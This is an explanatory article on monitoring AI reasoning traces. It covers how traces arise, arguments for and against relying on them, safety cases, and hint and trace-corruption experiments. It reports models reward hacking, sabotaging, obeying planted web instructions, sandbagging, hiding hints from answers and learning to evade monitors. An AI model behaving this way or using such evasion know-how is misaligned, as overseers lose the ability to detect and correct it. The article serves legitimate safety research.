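# Monitoring AI systems through their written reasoning, and what happens when their text is fed back to them

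## How written reasoning is produced and read

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning in ordinary language before they answer a question or take an action. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT), and AI companies have other models read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this monitoring the company's primary bet for checking how its models behave in situations that training did not cover, but added that OpenAI can rely on it less and less.

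Researchers disagree about how useful a model's written reasoning is for monitoring. Some see it as a rare and useful view into an otherwise opaque system. Sceptics reply that a fluent explanation may not match the computation behind an answer. Another concern is that text written by models is repeatedly fed back to models as input, and may carry information that no reader is looking for. Judging these claims requires knowing how a model produces text.

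### Tokens, layers and a multiplication

A language model handles text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. To choose a new token, the model runs all the text so far through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers produced by the previous one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass has the same number of successive steps for a hard question as for an easy one. The pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next pass.

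Take 48 × 27, and suppose that a model cannot reliably produce the product in a single pass. It can write that 48 × 20 = 960, that 48 × 7 = 336, and that 960 + 336 = 1,296. Once the model has written 960, that number enters the next pass at the bottom layer, just as if a user had typed it. The same goes for 336. By the last step the model faces an addition with both numbers in plain view, which is much easier than the original problem. (Here the text returns within a single answer; it can also return through notes, tools, other agents and later training.)

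Much of the network's computation never appears in the text. Selecting the split of 27 into 20 and 7, finding the digits of 960 and 336, and carrying a digit in the final sum all happened in the numbers inside the network's layers. A reader sees only the results of some steps.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explained why feeding a model's text back to it matters so much in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier AI systems. Information in a Transformer moves up the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but not down. A result that first forms in a high layer can therefore reach a low layer only if the model writes it out.

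Let $h_t^{\ell}$ be the network's internal numbers at token $t$ after layer $\ell$. The network computes $h_t^{\ell}$ from $h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_t^{\ell-1}$, the outputs of the layer below at this token and all earlier ones. In a model with $L$ layers, a chain of dependent steps therefore can't be longer than $L$ unless it passes through a written token. Each written token lets the chain return to the first layer, so a model that writes $n$ tokens before its answer can have a chain of up to $(n+1)L$ steps. For a model with 100 layers, a trace of 50 tokens raises the maximum from 100 steps to 5,100.

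The model carries forward more than the text. As the formula shows, later tokens can also draw on internal numbers that the network computed at earlier ones, which the software stores. While the model was writing 960, the network might already have worked out 336 and stored it for a later token to use. The written 336 would then report a result that already existed. The stored numbers can also hold far more information than the text. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while the software stores thousands of numbers for each token. So a long chain of steps has to go through the text, but a lot of information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones without being written down.

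These limits apply to the standard design. A model with recurrent depth instead passes the same text through its layers several times before writing the next token, which allows longer reasoning that never appears as text. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth.

### From a prompting technique to a training method

Researchers first asked models to write out their steps because the models then got more answers right. In an early version, described in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mostly for tasks involving computer programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), introduced the name "chain of thought" and brought the technique into wide use. Their method needed no new training.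 They put eight problems with step-by-step solutions into the prompt, and the model imitated the format on a new problem. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tried. It did not help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the improvement depended on the content of the steps. To check whether the model benefited only from producing more tokens before it answered, they had it write a row of dots in place of reasoning, and it performed about as well as with no reasoning. They also had it write its reasoning after the answer, to check whether the worked examples helped only by making it recall relevant knowledge, and the improvement again disappeared. For those models on those problems, then, the benefit came from meaningful steps written before the answer. The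 experiment covered prompted models from 2022, so it doesn't establish how later models use their text.

Wei and colleagues briefly mentioned the possibility of oversight. The second of four attractions they listed for the method was that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but they cautioned that how to fully explain the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

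Reasoning models are trained to use the technique. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Such a model is trained by reinforcement learning. It attempts problems, writing a long trace before each answer, and training strengthens whatever tended to precede a good result. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy kept rising both with more of this training and with more time to reason on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high school mathematicians in the United States, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Later models have far exceeded those scores, and according to AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?*, all top-performing language models now use a chain of thought.

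In the basic version of this training, the reward depends only on the outcome, not on the trace. Korbak and colleagues compared the trace to the model's internal numbers, which training shapes only through their contribution to a well-rewarded answer. A trace prompted from an ordinary chatbot is different, because it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the chatbot writes.

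Oversight was thus a by-product of a technique that people adopted for its performance. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled two years later that the company understood the potential of monitoring while it was developing reasoning models, and that it designed o1-preview to hide the trace from users so as to protect it from training pressure. OpenAI's announcement of September 2024 already gave monitoring as a reason for hiding the trace, so his account is probably not just hindsight.

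### What a monitor receives

A monitor is a person or, far more often, another language model that reads a system's trace, its actions or both, and flags misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and written planning. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, browsing or using other software. When the monitor flags something, the surrounding system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or pass the case on for closer review.

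In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent an official task, such as looking up an election result, and a second task to complete without attracting attention. The monitor's prompt contained the official task, an instruction about what to watch for, and a transcript of the run, but not the second task. Some transcripts included the agent's reasoning, and others included only its visible output and commands.

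The monitor then returned a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it was that the run deserved a flag. METR set the cut-off so that the monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only its official task. In one case the cut-off was 0.12, and a GPT-5 monitor without access to the reasoning gave 0.03 to a run in which the agent had carried out the second task, so the run was not flagged. A monitor's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate, since anyone can catch more by lowering the cut-off.

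The version of the trace that goes into the transcript depends on who runs the monitor. The raw trace consists of the tokens that the model wrote and took back in as input, and most outsiders never see it. With o1, OpenAI began showing users a model-written summary of the trace, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring. The argument from monitoring is that it works only if the model can write freely, so the company must not train the trace to comply with policy or please users. An untrained trace, however, may contain things that the company does not want users to read. Pachocki acknowledged a secondary motive, to prevent distillation, in which others train their own models on the traces, but maintained that monitorability had the higher priority. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that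 developers paid for reasoning tokens they could not see.

A summary is a poor substitute for the raw reasoning trace in oversight, because its words played no part in the monitored model's computation. The model that writes the summary may leave out the one odd remark that would have alerted a reader, or turn garbled text into tidy prose, which hides how readable the original was. Comparing companies' models is also harder when one company provides raw traces and another only summaries. METR had raw traces for OpenAI's GPT-5, and at OpenAI's request used only OpenAI models to monitor the runs in which it collected them. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it had only summaries. Seeing the reasoning helped the monitors much less with Claude, and METR could not say whether this was because the reasoning was summarised or because the monitors already caught Claude so often that they had little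 room to improve.

Publishing a model's raw reasoning would let many more people look for problems in it. It could also push developers who are worried about their reputation and lawsuits to train the model until its reasoning looked safe. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend either publishing the reasoning or withholding it.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI made its hopes for monitoring conditional on the trace being "faithful and legible". Faithfulness and legibility are separate properties, and neither is the same as monitorability.

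Legibility is how easily a reader can understand the trace as ordinary language. The Transformer's design forces long reasoning through tokens but does not guarantee legibility, because a model could in principle use the tokens with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues attribute the legibility of current traces to pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of human writing and develops a strong tendency to use words as people do.

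Faithfulness is how far a trace states the factors and steps that actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can determine a specified property of the system's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Its published definitions differ somewhat in scope. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that it can be caught when it does something undesirable. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lets the monitor use any available evidence, including actions and outputs, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) notes that a monitor might use actions or a model's internal numbers. Under these definitions, a system could still be quite monitorable even if its trace were worthless.

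A reasoning trace can be legible and useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. Suppose an agent must work out 48 × 27 by itself but has access to a file that contains the answer. The agent opens the file and copies out 1,296. In its trace, it mentions that the file lists 1,296, then writes out 960 + 336 as though the sum had led to the answer. The trace is legible, but it is unfaithful about the arithmetic, which played no part in producing the answer. A monitor checking for copying will still judge the case correctly, because the agent mentioned the file.

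If the trace doesn't mention the file, its remaining lines are still clear and mathematically true, but a monitor that reads only the trace has no evidence of the copying. A monitor that also sees the agent's commands can still catch it. If the agent instead records the copying accurately in a few cryptic symbols, the trace is faithful, but a human reader may not understand it.

Real traces raise the same difficulty in milder form. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer to a word problem. The reasoning was sound in 48 and faulty in the other two, where the researchers attributed the correct answer to coincidence. Although a reader can find that written steps fail to support an answer, reading cannot establish that the 48 sound traces were faithful, because a model may write a valid argument for an answer that it reached some other way.

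Researchers therefore need a different test for each property. For legibility, they can have another model rate how clear and coherent a trace is. For faithfulness, one approach is to alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. If someone changes 336 to 346 and the model goes on to answer 1,306, it was using the written number. If it still answers 1,296, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may already have had the answer or may have detected the mistake and corrected it. Researchers can measure monitorability more directly by letting agents misbehave in a test environment and counting how many the monitor catches.

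## The case for monitoring what models write while reasoning

People who favour monitoring argue that a model cannot do the most dangerous things without writing down part of the work in words that a reader can follow. They accept that a trace leaves out much of the computation behind an answer. If they are right, a trace that is incomplete, or even misleading about easy problems, can still reveal a plan to sabotage a company's software.

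Advocates of monitoring also see few alternatives. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) described monitoring as possibly "one of few tools we will have to oversee superhuman models". In the conference talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors, which would have left overseers with only behaviour to judge. "But we were lucky", he said, because the field ended up with models that reason in natural language before they act.

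### Early versions of the argument

Tamera Lanham, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of this case in August 2022, two years before the first widely used reasoning model. In her post *Externalized reasoning oversight*, she proposed making language models think out loud and checking their reasoning as well as their answers. The reasoning would have to be authentic, meaning it included every important step, contained no hidden information and actually led to the answer. Overseers could then block outputs that came from unacceptable reasoning or train the model to reason acceptably, though Lanham warned that such training might lead it to obscure its reasoning instead.

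Fabien Roger's *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023) argued that overseers don't need a model's written reasoning to be fully authentic, as long as it hides no crucial information. Making a model spell out every step that it could do in a single pass would severely limit its power, and nobody has a clear definition of a step. Ensuring that the stated reasons caused the answer is also hard, because models learn from human writing, which is full of wrong justifications. Roger replaced these requirements with a claim about computing limits, that a model cannot do an extremely hard task without writing down some of the relevant steps. A model that met these conditions might still give many made-up explanations, some of which would set off false alarms, but it could not work out a plan to defeat humanity without getting caught.

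Monitoring written reasoning would work if Roger's three hypotheses held. The first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks would have language models at their core, those models could not find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, and they would solve complex tasks by writing English text. He put the chance that all three hold at about 20%, assuming such systems arrive before 2030.

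Roger supported the claim about a single pass with a rough calculation. He expected that models with much more than 2,000 layers would be too expensive to train before 2030, so one pass would contain at most about 2,000 successive steps. A human neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to come up with a complex deception, or more than 100,000 successive steps. A model can take that many steps by writing out its reasoning. Even if only one token in ten advances the reasoning, 4,000 tokens allow 400 times as many successive steps as a single pass. The comparison with neurons is loose, and Roger conceded that trained networks may use their steps more efficiently than brains do. He also conceded that a model with extreme hacking skills might not need an elaborate plan.

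### Necessity: when a model has to write

By July 2025 the idea had support across the industry. Korbak and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, distinguished two reasons why a model's plans might appear in its trace. The model may have to write them down, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't have to.

Their argument from necessity has three premises:

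1. The most severe harms take planning and many dependent steps. Examples are a model that sabotages its developer's work, or one that copies itself out of the company's servers without anyone noticing (self-exfiltration).
2. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens.
3. Models learned language from people and by default use words as people do, so a reader can understand what they write.

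If all three hold, a model that attempts such a harm has to do some of the work where a monitor can read it.

The premise about layers has the firmest support because it follows from the network's design. It doesn't establish how hard a task must be before the limit matters. Researchers can find that out only by removing the written reasoning and testing what the model can still do. The premise about words describes only how models tend to use them. A model that gave its tokens private meanings would still have to write, but a monitor would learn nothing from the text.

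They called it an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, but thought it likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. The amount of reasoning required also depends on how much authority people have given the system. An agent that already runs a payment system can do serious damage with one command, without the planning it would need to break in. As companies hand over more high-stakes work to AI systems, the argument applies to a smaller share of possible harms.

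The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, which establish only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text. The incriminating part might not. Suppose an agent is rewriting complicated security software. It needs a long trace to get the engineering right, and the trace is accurate and readable. But the decision to leave out one check may be simple enough for the model to make within its layers, without writing it down. The argument works only if the harmful part of the task is itself too hard to do without written reasoning.

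A trace may also contain every step of a harmful plan without mentioning the harm, because the model never considered it. A monitor that looks for bad intentions would find none, so it would have to work out the plan's consequences itself.

Still, of the two arguments, only necessity makes a clean trace strong evidence of safety. If evaluators have shown that a model cannot do some harmful thing without writing about it, and the model has written nothing about it, then the model probably isn't doing it.

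### Propensity: when a model tends to write

Models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues collected examples from experiments in which models exploited flaws in their training tasks, manipulated data or obeyed malicious instructions planted on a website. The traces contained remarks such as "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI reported in March 2025 that models were similarly open about subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up when a problem was too hard. Korbak added in his talk that models often fail to keep information out of the trace even when told to.

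Developers have also used reasoning traces to identify models that only pretended to have desirable goals, sometimes before those models had done anything wrong. The traces help developers notice faulty evaluations, for instance when the model remembers the answers, fails because of a bug, or recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently in real use.

An admission of misbehaviour in a trace is good evidence that the model misbehaved, but a clean trace, one with no admission, is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, admits it in the trace in 80% of those, and never writes an admission in the other runs. A clean trace then lowers the chance that the model misbehaved from 1% to about 0.2%. If a later version still misbehaves in 1% of its runs but admits it in only 5% of those, a clean trace lowers the chance only to about 0.95%. An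 overseer who sees only the clean traces can't tell which version wrote them.

Models' habit of writing out their reasoning could weaken if they learn that someone is monitoring it, or if developers penalise long traces to save money and so lead models to leave out important steps. Korbak and colleagues expected monitoring to remain useful even then for tasks too hard to do without writing. But they could not say how much of the success so far came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so anyway. Today's success at catching misbehaviour therefore doesn't show how well monitoring would work if models wrote out less of their reasoning.

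The distinction also gives supporters an answer to experiments that found unfaithful traces. Korbak argued that researchers have concentrated too much on questions that a model can answer without a trace, where its reasoning can be "just performative". He pointed to work from METR and Google DeepMind suggesting that traces are more faithful on harder tasks. This reply is reasonable for hard tasks, but supporters who rely on it concede that traces can be unfaithful on easy ones, and more tasks become easy as models improve.

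### Rewarding the outcome and leaving the trace alone

Pachocki came to the subject through a different problem. Developers train a model in some situations and use it in others, and no satisfactory theory predicts how its behaviour will carry over. They have to observe what the model does, and he wanted to observe its reasoning as well as its actions. That works only if training has not taught the model to hide things in its reasoning.

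His argument is that training need not do so. Let $z$ be a trace, $y$ the answer or action that follows it, and $r(y)$ the reward. The reward that a trace can expect is

$$V(z)=\sum_y P(y\mid z)\,r(y).$$

The wording of the trace affects the reward only by changing what the model does next. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. In one attempt, the model writes in its trace that it will cheat by copying the expected results into the program. In another, it writes the same program without mentioning cheating. Both attempts earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one. If the developers subtract a penalty for traces that look bad, the attempt that doesn't mention cheating scores higher, even though the program is identical.

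By the same reasoning, training does not favour the candid attempt either. Pachocki acknowledged that a model may not write out bad tendencies that it can act on without written reasoning. He claimed that monitoring can cover "exactly the capability increase from reasoning". If a model could carry out three of ten dangerous tasks with no written reasoning and eight with it, a monitor would at best cover the five that the reasoning made possible. He found this appealing as models grow, because the more a model gains from longer reasoning, the more of its ability depends on text that someone can read.

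His statement that the trace has "no direct incentive" to hide anything does not rule out indirect pressure, and Korbak and colleagues described how it can arise. The same network usually writes both the trace and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the traces too. People who rate answers may also see the traces and mark an answer down because of something in them. Developers then train a reward model (a model that predicts such ratings) on those judgements and use it to train the AI, so the contents of the traces influence the reward even though nobody scored the traces themselves.

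This explains why OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning trace from users. If users had seen the raw text, their complaints and ratings would have given the company reasons to train the model to clean it up, and that training would have given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. OpenAI's secondary motive was to stop others from training on the traces. Either motive would lead to hiding them, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

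### A safety case in two parts

A safety case sets out, claim by claim, a developer's evidence that its model won't cause a disaster. Developers have mostly argued that their models aren't capable enough to cause one, but that argument gets weaker with each generation of models. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposed a replacement that makes the same distinction as Pachocki. Developers would first show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without written reasoning, and then that a monitor can detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning adds.

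Schulz sketched this argument for self-exfiltration. Evaluators would show that the model fails the tasks involved in escaping from its servers when it can't reason in writing. In deployment, a monitor would flag any written reasoning about escape so that the developer could stop the model. The developer would also need evidence that the model can't disguise such reasoning well enough to evade the monitor. Even then, every other route to catastrophe would need its own argument, which couldn't rely on the trace if the route involved no readable reasoning.

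The safety case requires only that the model be unable to cause a catastrophe through silent reasoning, and the tests without a trace have already measured what such reasoning can achieve. The trace therefore doesn't have to be fully faithful. The model may fill it with irrelevant remarks, or solve harmless problems silently and invent the explanation afterwards.

Those tests are harder to run than they sound. A model that isn't allowed to write a trace can still reason in its visible answer, which makes it look more capable without a trace than it is. Underestimating what a model can do without a trace is more dangerous, because it makes the model look safe. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots did not help their models, but Schulz cited a later experiment in which meaningless filler tokens did help, since each extra token gives the network more room to compute in parallel.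 Evaluators who remove the trace would miss that ability. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Evaluators would have to test the monitor by trying to help the model evade it. For a monitor that guards a widely used model, Schulz set a strict standard under which the safety case fails if any prompt enables evasion. Such a model will probably come across descriptions of evasion, including research papers on the subject. The standard can be looser if developers use the monitor only to look for bad tendencies before release, because they can then control what the model reads.

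Training, as well as prompts, can produce evasion. Existing models learned to evade a monitor completely when researchers trained them against it for long enough, so a model would fail a test that required it to withstand unlimited training of this kind. Developers would instead have to argue that the model's ordinary training exerted less pressure than that. Schulz called a rigorous comparison an open problem, so the most exact version of the case for monitoring remains incomplete. Sandbagging adds to the problem, since a model might pretend that it cannot evade the monitor.

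### Conditions that researchers can test

OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that monitorability is a core pillar of its safety cases, and it has so far relied partly on reasoning traces to provide it. Whether a trace can support a safety case depends on several claims, each of which researchers can test for a given model and kind of harm.

1. The model fails at the harmful task when it can't reason in writing, even if evaluators allow it filler text and try hard to bring out its best performance. Pachocki reported that better pretraining is making models much smarter without any written reasoning, which shrinks the set of tasks for which this holds.

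2. Long chains of reasoning still have to pass through text. This depends on how many successive steps a model can take before it writes a token. After the reports about recurrent depth in Astra, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in frontier models, Astra included, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. A doubling would keep the limit in place but let a model do harder tasks silently. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned in the same article that greatly increasing the number of loops would destroy monitorability.

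3. The words in the trace carry the meaning that they appear to carry. One test that Schulz described is to train a model normally and then have a separate model rephrase its trace while it works. If performance doesn't drop, the model was probably not relying on a private code in the original wording.

4. The model can't leave the relevant reasoning out, or disguise it, and still complete the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this inability as reassuring. The company's later study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase such control.

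5. Training has not rewarded the model for keeping things out of its trace, whether directly or through ratings and rewards aimed at something else. Developers can inspect their reward rules for direct pressure, and compare monitorability before and after a stage of training to look for the indirect kind. Pachocki wrote that the boundary is getting harder to maintain, because models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise many of those exchanges.

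6. The monitor catches the harmful reasoning, with few enough false alarms for the operator to act on them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced evaluations of monitorability and reported that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. An acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm costs. Korbak and colleagues noted that even a monitor with many of them can be useful if the operator can cheaply have the model try again. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, called for standards for measuring monitorability and for developers to use the results when deciding whether to deploy a model.

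## The case that written reasoning does not show the real computation

Sceptics point out that a model writes its reasoning trace the same way it writes an email, one token at a time. No component keeps a log of what the layers did and prints it out. A trace may describe the computation correctly, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that many researchers nonetheless treat traces as records of the model's computation. They estimated that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They worry that people will trust traces too much. If a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the trace lists no obstacles, engineers will look for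 the fault in the wrong place.

Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally. The network combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which stored the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup. So a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic. But the model gave this description after the answer, so the answer couldn't have depended on it. A reasoning trace, by contrast, comes before the answer and may contribute to it.

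Barez and colleagues attribute such mismatches partly to parallel computation. To divide 24 by 3, a network might simultaneously recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and work out the division. A sentence that describes one of these routes omits the others. Traces can also contain mistakes that the model corrects without comment. In one case, a model wrote that the hypotenuse of a triangle was 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step. Following the written steps would have led to a different answer, so the 13 must have come from computation that the trace didn't show.

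Under one definition, a written trace is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. Requiring sound steps makes this definition stricter than the usual meaning of "faithful", because a model that reasons badly and accurately writes down its bad reasoning would not meet it.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can't usually check a trace against the real computation, because they don't know what the real computation was. The hint experiment gets around this by planting one cause that the researchers know about. It has four steps:

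1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The disclosure rate is how often the trace acknowledges the hint when the hint changed the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 30 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of those 30 traces, its disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 questions are excluded because the hint did not change the answer.

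Turpin and colleagues ran an early test in 2023, on models that wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. In one experiment, the prompt included example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy dropped by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models wrote justifications for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the ordering. Even *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post critical of how people use such results, accepts that this one rules out the naive picture that the question influences the answer only through the written reasoning.

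### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Tamera Lanham, who in 2022 had proposed overseeing models through their reasoning, led a different kind of test at Anthropic. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. They tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

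The researchers first cut each trace short at various points and made the model answer from what was left. On three sets of science questions, the full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time compared with no trace. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The researchers also inserted mistakes, and on one problem the model was plainly using the trace. The problem required taking 24% of 30%, which gives the correct answer of 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

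Two further tests indicated that the traces helped that model through their ordinary meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the model wasn't just benefiting from extra time to compute. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a private code in the phrasing.

The tasks may differ because the model needs written reasoning for some and not for others. On the easiest science questions it scored 96% with or without a trace, so it probably knew the answers already. On AQuA, a trace raised its score from 28% to 43%. But on a set of logic questions, the trace barely improved accuracy yet often changed the answer, which doesn't fit this pattern.

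Larger models also relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later examined whether this pattern held in other model families. As the paper's title suggests, the measure can make an accurate model look unfaithful. A model that can answer correctly without a trace will give the same answer with one, and the measure counts this as unfaithful even if the trace describes the computation well.

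More recent studies have tracked when reasoning models settle on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, small classifiers that predict something about a model from its internal numbers. On easy recall questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could, and the paper called the reasoning after that early point "performative". It found much more genuine reasoning on difficult science questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

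These results cast doubt on the last part of many traces, but not on the steps that led the model to its answer. Boppana and colleagues also found that when a response includes backtracking or a statement of sudden insight, the model's internal prediction has usually shifted during that response, so at least some of the visible hesitation is real.

### What reasoning models disclose

Reasoning models might disclose more than other models, since they are trained to rely on long traces. In an early comparison by Chua and Evans, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.

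Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported lower rates. It used six kinds of hints and measured how often models acknowledged the ones that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises two further findings. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace was not a sign of fuller disclosure. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

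Young then repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects, with and without hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Each hint cited a Stanford professor, the model's own earlier answer, a metadata tag, the automated grading system or a stolen answer key, or else rearranged the options. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a Claude model acting as judge found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size.

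A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the trace with the answer a user would see. It covered 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, a slightly different count because of how the study filtered the data. A program searched the trace and the answer separately for words associated with the hint.

| Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the answer | Cases | Share of all 10,506 cases |
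|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |

The 55.4% and 11.8% figures are shares of all the cases in which a model followed the hint. Of the 9,222 traces that contained hint words, 63% came with an answer that contained none.

Hint words appeared in 88% of the traces but only 33% of the answers, so people who read only the answers would miss the hint more often than people who read the traces. Many of the answers were a single letter, with no mention of the hint. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out in its trace that option A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, decided to go with C, and then answered only "C".

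Other answers were more misleading. On a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a medical reason to prefer option B. The model then chose the hinted option D and justified it with an explanation about diluted urine that was not in the trace. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's traces included plans to leave things out of the answer, which raises the separate question of whether the model was concealing information deliberately.

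### Why the rates differ so much

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. In another paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three methods. Searching for key phrases gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. Sending the unclear cases to a panel of three AI models raised it to 82.6%. The Claude judge, which had to decide whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint, gave 69.7%. For the hint about the professor, the panel method gave 97.3% and the Claude judge 53.9%. This hint had the highest rate of any under the panel method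 but the second lowest under the Claude judge, presumably because a trace can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason.

The keyword search behind the 55.4% figure is even cruder. It looked for words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in a trace for other reasons, and it missed paraphrases.

Deciding which answers a hint changed is also difficult. In an earlier Anthropic version of the test, the hint gave the correct answer, and the researchers assumed that a model had used the hint if it answered wrongly without it and correctly with it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this assumption by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 questions twice, without any hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and got 16 of those right the second time. A model that switches to the correct answer by chance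 has no use of the hint to disclose, so counting these cases makes it look less faithful than it is. Anthropic's later paper corrected for random guessing, though METR doubted that the correction accounts for a model that has already ruled out some options. Young's design is less affected, because a chance switch is less likely to land on one particular wrong answer.

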